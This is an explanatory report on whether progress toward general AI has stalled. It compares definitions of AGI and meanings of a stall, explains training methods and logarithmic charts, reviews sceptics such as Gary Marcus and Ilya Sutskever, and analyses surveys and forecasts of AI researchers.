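# Is progress toward general AI stalling, and which innovation policies could speed it up?

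## What is general AI, and what would a stall be?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds, such as playing chess or translating a letter. For most of the field's history, its successful systems each did one such task well. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would match or exceed people at nearly all such tasks. Some researchers, including the psychologist Gary Marcus in a 2017 essay, have argued that progress toward that goal had stalled and that a large public effort should revive it. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what "general" and "stalled" mean.

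### Narrow, general and self-directed

A narrow AI system performs well on one kind of task and cannot transfer that skill to others. Stockfish, a chess program that anyone can run on a laptop, beats every human player but can do nothing else. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow because it reached its strength by playing itself more than five million times and carried nothing over from one game to the next. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade performance separately from generality. In their table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Stockfish and AlphaZero hold the top grade for narrow systems, "superhuman", while the 2023 version of ChatGPT has the lowest grade for general systems, about level with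 an unskilled person.

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The same model can summarise a contract, write a program and answer a chemistry question without being retrained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for such systems, but they are not yet fully general. The report describes their abilities as "jagged", since a system may excel on a difficult test and then fail at something basic. Most of the interesting progress happens between narrow and general AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore use five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises their complaint about the older scheme,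 which is that it has only two categories, narrow and general.

An AI agent is usually a language model plus software that lets it act. When given a faulty program, a plain language model suggests a fix, while an agent opens the files, tries a fix, runs the program and tries another if the first fails. A fully self-directed system would choose its own subgoals, work for long periods without human correction and learn from the results. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person and still be completed by an AI at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system can be self-directed without being broad, as with a chess program that plays a whole game without help. The reverse is also possible, since a chatbot may discuss almost anything but stop after each reply.

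### Three definitions of general AI

In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said general AI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined general AI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. That answer would be very hard to defend under some of the stricter definitions in use.

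The longest-running surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They are also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although the two questions sound nearly identical, researchers in the December 2024 round gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap a year earlier and could not explain it. One of their guesses is that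 people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a more exact threshold, used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of scientists, economists, industry figures and skilled forecasters. To meet it, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

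*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without reference to wages or occupations. Its many co-authors include Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper draws on the psychology of human intelligence testing to identify ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

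| | High-level machine intelligence | Expert panel's definition | Ability-by-ability definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Grace and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Human yardstick | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Well-educated adult |
| Scope | Every task | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Ten mental abilities |
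| Physical work | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Cost | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost | No limit |
| On the market? | Not necessary | Necessary | Not necessary |

A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. One that outdoes nearly every lawyer, programmer and analyst, but costs three times their pay and cannot wire a house, could meet the panel's definition and would fail the survey's on two counts. An all-rounder with good recall and quick reasoning but no professional expertise could get full marks from Hendrycks and colleagues and would fall far short of the panel's threshold. Because Hendrycks and colleagues weight abilities equally, a system with full marks on nine and no capacity to store new memories would score 90%. They warn that it would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the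 total.

The three definitions barely cover self-direction, though the survey's word "unaided" partly implies it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ability-by-ability approach omits autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step. By contrast, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, has used a definition that covers expert-level work "including complex, months-long projects". This comes close to requiring autonomy, since nobody completes such a project one prompt at a time.

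### Four things that "stalled" can mean

A stall is a lasting fall in the rate of improvement on some measure, whether or not improvement stops completely. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, has a separate scenario for each case. In "Progress Slows", the best systems improve by smaller steps, while in "Progress Stalls", their abilities stay roughly the same but businesses keep finding uses for them. The choice of measure matters in both cases, but people who announce a stall often don't name one.

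People who say AI is stalling may mean that yearly gains are shrinking on benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems with known answers that researchers use to track progress. They may instead mean that systems are getting better at what they already do well but gaining no new abilities. Hobbs and colleagues allow for milder versions of this, "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", in which progress continues overall but one group of abilities lags behind. A third possible meaning is that the length of the jobs people can hand to AI without supervision has stopped growing. A fourth is that output, employment and wages have barely changed, whatever the systems can do in a laboratory.

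Economic effects can trail far behind the technology. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it affects society. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag for AI may be shorter. But Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also treats adoption and job losses as uncertainties separate from the pace of the technology.

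A hypothetical AI tax assistant shows how independently the four can change. In its first year, its score on the accountants' examination rises from 40% to 80%, but it handles only tax, an accountant has to correct it every few minutes, and the firm that uses it completes no more work than before. In the second year, the score rises only to 84%, but the assistant can now also manage payroll and correspondence. In the third year, its score and range of work don't change, but it can complete a client's entire return on its own over several days. The firm's output is still flat because the law requires an accountant to check and sign every page. In the fourth year, Parliament repeals that rule, and output rises sharply even though the developer has released nothing new.

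The real data follow the same pattern, but less neatly. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Over the same period, Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment. Under the ability-by-ability definition, the total score for OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 57% between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Two people who watch different lines on this chart will disagree about whether AI has stalled, even if both read the data correctly.

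### How developers make current systems

Almost all leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. Training changes the strengths of these connections, called the model's parameters, until the output improves. Four methods have driven recent progress, and Todd finds that all four are still working.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text or other data. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. A probability of one in two therefore brings a smaller penalty than one in a hundred. Billions of small corrections to the parameters reduce the average penalty, and in the process the model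 learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Researchers have found that performance improves predictably as parameters, data and computing power grow, and they call these patterns scaling laws. Hobbs and colleagues report that since 2010 the number of parameters in leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year, training data 2.6-fold and computing power more than fourfold. They add that the laws are patterns in past data and do not guarantee that further scaling will bring useful gains.

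Reinforcement learning is training by reward. AlphaZero learned this way, with a win as the reward. For a language model, the developer sets a problem, lets the model make many attempts and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can easily check the result, such as whether a program runs, and less well when the result is harder to grade, such as a business plan. Developers usually use reinforcement learning after pretraining, along with other refinements, in a stage called post-training.

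A developer can also improve results without changing a model's parameters, by spending more computation when the system answers. So-called reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words of them, before they give a final answer. Better answers then take more time and money, which is one reason the expert panel's definition has a cost ceiling. Without one, a system might reach professional standard only at a price no employer would accept. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Someone who tracked only model size could have mistaken that shift for a stall.

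Agent software, or scaffolding, is the program around the model. It passes the model a goal, carries out the commands the model produces, returns the results and repeats until the job is finished. It can also keep notes or search a database, which partly makes up for a model that retains nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these aids as workarounds that hide a missing ability, and expect them to fail on work that takes days or weeks. Better scaffolding can still let an agent complete longer tasks without any change to the model.

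### Why the charts are logarithmic

Quantities in AI tend to multiply. Computing power that grows fourfold a year grows about a billionfold in fifteen years, and on an ordinary chart all but the last year or two would look flat. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is the same step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a trend is steady on a logarithmic scale and has just gone from 2% to 4%, the right guess for a system at 10% is 20%, not the 12% that people would naturally get by adding two points. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this in early 2025, when his forecasts came out too low.

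On a logarithmic chart, steady multiplication appears as a straight line and a stall as a bend toward the horizontal. Whether progress appears to be slowing can depend on the scale. Suppose an agent's time horizon is 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years, and then 12, 16 and 20. Each of the last three years adds four hours, as much as the best year before them, so a linear chart shows no slowdown. But the growth rate falls from 100% to 50%, then 33%, then 25%, so a logarithmic chart does show one. Equal steps on a logarithmic chart don't necessarily have equal practical value, since going from one minute to two is the same size step as going from one month to two.

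Test scores are also hard to interpret because they cannot exceed 100%. A score of 50% can double only once, so the curve has to flatten however good the system becomes. A flat line near the top of an old test is therefore weak evidence of a stall. One remedy is to plot the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. A rise from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds, from 9 to 19, much as a rise from 2% to 4% does.

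### Three kinds of innovation policy

Innovation policy is government action meant to change the speed or direction of research, and how much it can help depends on what is holding progress back. More research grants would have done little for the tax firm in its third year, when the obstacle was a rule about signatures. Governments can use three kinds of measures. Funding pays for research through grants, prizes or public computing power. Institutions, such as a national laboratory or a joint international project, bring researchers and equipment together under one management. Laws set what developers may do, including which data they may train on and where they may build.

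## Why have experts said that progress had stalled?

Experts have said several times that AI progress had stalled, most prominently in 2017, in late 2024 and in August 2025. When Marcus made the claim in 2017, the best-known systems recognised images or played games. By 2024 the claims were about language models, and some of the doubters worked at the companies that built them. The complaint changed each time, so each claim needs to be judged separately.

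### Evidence for a stall

Showing that progress has slowed takes test results from at least three dates, because two results give only one rate of improvement. Most of the evidence that people have offered comes from a single date, so it has some value but is limited in what it can prove.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A failed example | The system is unreliable at that task | How often it fails, and whether the next version will |
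| A benchmark gap | How far the system trails people or rivals on a fixed test | Whether the gap is closing |
| A flattening curve | One method or measure is yielding smaller gains | Whether another method will take over |
| An argument from architecture | Why a weakness might persist | Whether new training or added tools can get round it |
| A record of broken promises | The people who made them deserve less trust | What the technology can do |

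### Marcus and deep learning, 2017 to 2022

The New York Times published Gary Marcus's essay "Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck" in July 2017. Most of the extracts in New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) describe AI failures. Robots fell over while opening doors, driverless cars kept needing human help, and image-recognition systems mistook yellow and black stripes for a school bus. Marcus wrote that no machine could read as reliably as a sixth grader.

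Marcus blamed the stall on the dominant method, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to find statistical patterns in data. He called what these networks learn "bottom-up" knowledge. People also have "top-down" knowledge, meaning ideas about how the world works. In a passage quoted in Memex's *Despite the hype, AI is stuck*, Marcus describes his three-year-old daughter climbing out of a café chair backward, through the gap between the seat and the back. She had never seen anyone do it and got it right without trial and error. Marcus wanted an international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to build a new kind of AI that combined both kinds of knowledge.

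At a seminar that November, Marcus added that inventors had been promising all-purpose AI for six decades and it still hadn't arrived, as MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations* (2017) reports. He was right, but it hadn't arrived by 1987 either, so its absence is a good reason to distrust promises but little evidence of whether progress was slowing in 2017.

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning and suggested that it "may well be approaching a wall". The closest he came to showing that progress was slowing was citing a remark by François Chollet, then at Google, that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. Marcus based most of his case on an argument about architecture, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997.

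In that experiment, Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output. He trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some that were not in the training data, but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network returned 14 (1110), because the last digit had been 0 in every training example. Marcus concluded that neural networks can fill in the gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them.

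He found the same weakness in newer systems. The researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen models that answered questions about short passages. When they added irrelevant sentences to the passages, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. This is much better evidence than a misread school bus, because the failure recurred across many systems and had a plausible cause.

Even so, Marcus's argument predicts trouble only on problems far from the training data, and it doesn't establish how much useful work involves such problems. Training a model on a large share of everything people have written leaves far fewer of them. People now ask chatbots every day about questions like the two Marcus gave as examples of problems beyond the reach of any training set: how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and whether to major in mathematics or neuroscience.

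One of his own suggestions helped bring that about. The first of the four alternatives in *Deep Learning* was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. Pretraining on raw text is a form of this, though it is still deep learning. He also warned of another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding like the one in the 1970s, but by late 2024 OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in a single round.

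In a 2022 essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that the scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever, according to Newport's August 2025 New Yorker article, *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* Marcus says the people who ridiculed him included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, who later became a prominent critic of language models himself. The essay was poorly timed, because GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and was a large advance on GPT-3. The argument was still reasonable, since the researchers who described the scaling laws had admitted in an appendix to their 2020 paper that they had no solid theory to explain them.

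### Disappointing models in late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that improvement in OpenAI's GPT models appeared to be slowing. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes its report that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, beat its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Some employees doubted that Orion was any better at writing code. Bloomberg then reported that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

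Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling early on, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). Hu and Tong also mention some likely causes: companies had used up the easily accessible text, electricity was short, and a training run on hundreds of chips could fail after months of work.

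These reports did compare rates of progress, since they covered three successive models and found that the second improvement was smaller than the first. But they relied largely on anonymous employees and covered only pretraining. Some people drew much broader conclusions. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* that the "bigger is better" approach was bound to reach a limit. Altman replied, "There is no wall." CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* pointed out that pretraining is only one part of how companies develop AI.

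The companies had already begun to work on the other parts. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first reasoning models, which take longer over each answer. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. In late 2024 OpenAI used this approach to pass ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that Chollet had designed to be easy for people and hard to memorise, at about $4,500 a question. A year later the same performance cost $11 a question, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that follows AI.

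Sutskever therefore seems to have been right about pretraining in 2024. Anyone who took his remark to mean that AI would stop improving was wrong. His claim about pretraining may now be out of date too, since the pretraining record OpenAI published in November 2026 shows faster gains this year.

### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Altman had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Within an hour, gamblers on the prediction market Polymarket cut the chance they gave OpenAI of having the best model at the end of the month from 75% to 14%. Two days later, Marcus attacked the model at length in *GPT-5*, reporting that it still broke the rules of chess, misunderstood pictures, and scored below a rival, Grok 4, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. He also cited a new Arizona State University study that found step-by-step reasoning breaks down on problems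 unlike the training data. Marcus saw this as the weakness he had demonstrated with odd and even numbers.

He also defined a wall as "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." This is a much weaker claim than that progress has stalled. By that definition, AI could hit a wall even in its fastest year of progress, if some abilities, such as playing chess, didn't improve.

Examples of GPT-5 failing were hard to interpret because the name covered several models. Software chose which model answered, and users often couldn't tell which one they had. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), noted that in one independent comparison GPT-5 ranked first on its highest setting but below the older GPT-4.1 on its lowest. A screenshot of a silly mistake might therefore show only that the software had picked a weaker version. The newsletter Understanding AI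 called GPT-5 a solid model that performed at least as well as any other.

Newport argued more carefully that pretraining had produced the great leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that companies turned to post-training when those gains faltered. He compared this to tuning a car instead of building a better one, and said the resulting improvements were real but narrow. In a shorter piece on his own site, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he asks whether current AI might be about as good as it will get for a while.

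The broadest measure of progress from the period, an index that the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmarks, doesn't support him. The best available model's score had risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in the middle of that faster trend. The release schedule may explain part of the disappointment. OpenAI had released o1, o3 and several smaller models since GPT-4, so customers had already received much of the progress before GPT-5 came out.

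Newport also asked sceptics for predictions about money, which are easier to check. The technology analyst Ed Zitron said that generative AI was a $50 billion market, and Marcus said $50 billion or perhaps $100 billion. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ended 2025 with combined sales of about $30 billion a year, nearly five times the level of a year earlier. If those sales doubled, the three companies alone would pass Zitron's figure.

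### What language models might lack

Later in 2025, several leading researchers criticised language models on different grounds. They generally accepted that the models were improving but doubted that the current method could produce general AI. In a survey published that year, 76% of respondents also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October interview that useful agents would take about a decade. Roytburg (2025) wrote in Fortune that the interview "sent shockwaves through the tech world". In the transcript, which Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy complains that agents cannot use a computer properly or remember what someone tells them. He had just written nanochat, a small, complete program for building a chatbot, and had found coding agents "not net useful". He had written his own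 routine for coordinating eight chips, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one.

Karpathy also criticised reinforcement learning. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, training strengthens every step in those three, including any wrong turns. A person would go back over the solution and work out which steps had helped. He admitted that his estimate of a decade was an intuition from about fifteen years in the field.

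Karpathy's point about coding agents soon looked outdated. By February 2026, programmers were telling 80,000 Hours that agents had transformed their work. A Google engineer said that Anthropic's Claude Code had taken an hour to reproduce a prototype of a system whose design her team had explored for a year. Her example doesn't fully answer Karpathy, whose complaint was about unusual code, but it suggests that agents can help with serious work. His point about memory has held up better. In the summer of 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

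Sutskever gave a different explanation in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published by Patel in November 2025. He says that models generalise much worse than people do. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after only 100. The second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that AI models resemble the first. He suspects that companies design their training around the tests they want their models to pass. That would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a benchmark but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and later bring back the first.

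Sutskever concluded that the "age of scaling", which he dated roughly from 2020 to 2025, was giving way to a new age of research, but he didn't say that progress would end. He had a stake in this view, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to try a different approach, though Altman's company had an even larger stake in the opposite view.

The critics disagree about what should come next. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants "world models" that learn from physical data as well as language. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn from their own experience, much as animals do. According to R&D World, Sutton has praised Marcus for being the first to make the case against language models. But Marcus wants engineers to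 build in more knowledge of the world, while Sutton is best known for arguing that general methods with more computing power always win. Their agreement about language models is some evidence that the models have a real weakness, but it is not evidence that either man's remedy would work.

### Why opinion swung twice

Forecasts of the time until general AI shortened in early 2025, lengthened in the second half of the year and shortened again in early 2026. The best account of the first two swings is *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. Wiblin and many others were impressed by how much the first reasoning models could suddenly do. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI now knew how to build general AI. Over the following year, however, the forecast on the website Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

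One reason, according to Wiblin, was that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, mostly didn't make them better at messier work. Developers had hoped the skill would carry over, but a model that had become excellent at algebra still couldn't reliably book a flight.

The gains also turned out to be expensive. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but there weren't enough chips in the world to give every question ten or a hundred minutes. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human programmer. Using more reinforcement learning instead was expensive too. Ord estimated that it might be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining, because a model can write hundreds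 of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right.

Wiblin himself wasn't sure that this reasoning was correct. Every method the companies have scaled up has eventually brought smaller returns, and so far they have always found another. Arguing from this track record has the same weakness as Marcus's list of broken promises, because past success doesn't guarantee that the next method exists.

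Opinion reversed within weeks. On the same day in early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and each company said its model had helped build itself. In an update that month, 80,000 Hours also qualified the case for pessimism. Epoch AI had pointed out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, so an agent that is unaffordable now may soon be affordable. Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning relied on limited data from o1 and o3. Several researchers added that efficiency was the wrong test, because reinforcement learning lets models do things they previously couldn't do at all. Older models almost never completed programming tasks that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long the models had to think, while newer ones can often complete tasks that would take a person hours.

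Models may simply have become good enough to be worth using at work, and the update doesn't conclude that the technology had suddenly sped up. A translation program that improves steadily will attract few customers while it makes a mistake in every sentence, but many once it makes only one per page. 80,000 Hours thinks opinion was probably too pessimistic at some times and too optimistic at others.

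### The sceptics' position in 2026

Marcus still thinks he was right. He explains why in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which he wrote after METR estimated a time horizon of at least sixteen hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He accepts that Mythos is very good at coding, but points out that METR's headline figure requires only a 50% success rate and covers only software tasks. He also compares people who extend the curve indefinitely to parents who see a baby double in weight in four months and expect it to keep doubling until college. Growth of that kind does have to end, but the comparison doesn't show when.

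He also says that his 2022 essay was about pure scaling, meaning only larger models and more data. He thinks much of the recent progress probably comes from symbolic tools, which are conventional programs that follow explicit rules. A code interpreter, for example, runs code that a model has written and reports any errors. Marcus has long argued for "neurosymbolic" systems that combine such tools with neural networks, and he sees the success of coding agents as evidence that he was right.

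This is a fair defence of the 2022 essay, since companies did add other methods when larger pretraining runs disappointed, and the best agents do rely on conventional software. It is a weaker defence of his claims in 2017 and 2018 that AI was stuck and that deep learning itself might be nearing a wall, because deep learning is still at the centre of every leading system.

Marcus also does not measure how much the tools contribute. That would require testing old and new models with and without the same tools. If an old model with modern tools did nearly as well as a new one, he would be largely right. But the ten-minute limit on older models suggests that training matters a great deal too, and a code interpreter only helps a model that can write useful programs. His claim that these methods work best in coding and mathematics, where software can check the result, is better supported.

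The sceptics have also shortened their own timelines. Marcus and LeCun once thought an AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was possible at all. Both now put it at roughly ten years, according to policy researcher Helen Toner, whose article 80,000 Hours cites. Marcus told Newport that new techniques could bring general AI as early as the 2030s. In the summer of 2026, he said the "singularity", the point at which technological growth escapes human control, would not come this decade.

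Yoshua Bengio, who like LeCun is called a "godfather of AI," told The Guardian that progress would probably continue, but that researchers might meet an unforeseen difficulty and fail to solve it quickly. He called this a "minority scenario" and said it could cause a financial crash because investors have staked trillions of dollars on steady progress.

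## What do surveys and forecasts of AI researchers show?

Marcus, Sutskever and the other critics are a handful of prominent people, so surveys give a better idea of how many researchers share their doubts. Four surveys have published results since March 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, polled the field for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors of AI papers four times since 2016, published its latest round in September 2026, and Portfolio.hu gives the main figures. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of its expert panel in spring 2026. The newest survey is the Cybernews poll described by Playtech.

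| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Before March 2025 | 475 people: 67% in academia, 19% in companies, about 20% students | 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 |
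| Expert panel | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public | Experts: 80% chance of general AI before 2100, most likely around mid-century |
| Cybernews | 1 to 9 October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | 22.3% said general AI exists; 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough |

### Doubting the method and expecting an early date

Others soon cited the 76% figure as evidence against the companies' forecasts. Fortune (2025) printed it beside a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that general AI "could come as early as 2026". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) used it in much the same way. But AAAI had asked whether a particular method would work, and a respondent who said no may still expect general AI soon by another route.

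The 76% figure may also describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. The phrase "scaling up current approaches" is also vague. OpenAI's first reasoning models were a few months old at the time, and a respondent could have counted them either as a current approach or as a new idea that went beyond scaling.

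Cybernews asked 103 people about both methods and dates, which makes its poll useful despite the small sample. Its percentages work out to 54 people who said general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 20 who said current methods are enough, and 27 who said they might be. On timing, 23 said general AI already exists, 25 expected it within two years, and 20 expected it in three to five years. Those 68 people and the 54 who said a breakthrough is needed add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have said both that general AI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years.

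These answers are compatible, because a breakthrough can come quickly. Marcus, for example, doubts the method but thinks general AI could arrive in the 2030s. A researcher who thinks the missing idea has a 15% chance of being found in any given year should put the chance of finding it within five years at 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The chance is higher if AI systems help with the search, and 26.2% of the Cybernews respondents thought AI can already improve itself with little human involvement. Researchers also disagree about how big an idea has to be to count as a breakthrough.

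### The dates

AI Impacts asks AI researchers when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, its term for machines that outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight years of that drop reflect the time that passed between the first and last surveys, and the other 19 reflect the earlier forecast date.

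The largest shift, between 2022 and 2023, came after the release of ChatGPT. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two in 2023, so the change of sample may account for part of the shift. Dates in the 2040s also appeared in a survey from 2012 and 2013, whose median answer was 2040 to 2050 (Müller and Bostrom, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). That survey asked different people a different question, but after twelve years of progress, researchers' forecasts seem to be back to roughly where the earlier group's were.

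The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the members will agree that general AI exists. It also asked when this would happen, if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, but their median year was 2047.

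The 2050 date assumes that general AI arrives at all. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, well after AI Impacts' 2042, even though the panel answered more than a year later and its definition leaves out physical work and allows five times the human cost. But the panel also requires a product on the market and the agreement of other members, which may explain some of the difference. The institute also asked what would enable or block general AI by 2040, but its summary leaves out the answers.

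The Cybernews respondents were much bolder, and two-thirds said that general AI exists or is at most five years away. Cybernews set a lower bar for general AI than the panel did, and the survey's timing may have mattered too. A few weeks earlier, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined the term. The survey had only 103 respondents, so even if the sample were random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

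### How reliable are the answers?

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, down from 15% a year earlier. Both rates are ordinary for a survey of this size, and another large survey of AI researchers got only 4%. A low rate biases the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 it also looked up many of the people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to take part and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, so the forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied.

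The AI Impacts survey has a bigger gap in its coverage of researchers at the leading companies, because it finds respondents through published papers and these companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Their staff see new models first, but they also have a financial reason to be optimistic. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier, but it is harder to say whether it would make the date more accurate.

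The wording of the questions makes a much larger difference. The clearest example is the 56-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (2042) and the full automation of labour (2098). The date for full automation was even later in earlier rounds, at 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, according to Sarma and colleagues. Yet a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect people to build such machines and then leave them idle for generations, and probably few do. AI Impacts chooses at random who gets which question, so the two groups should hold much the same views, and the gap has to come mainly from the wording.

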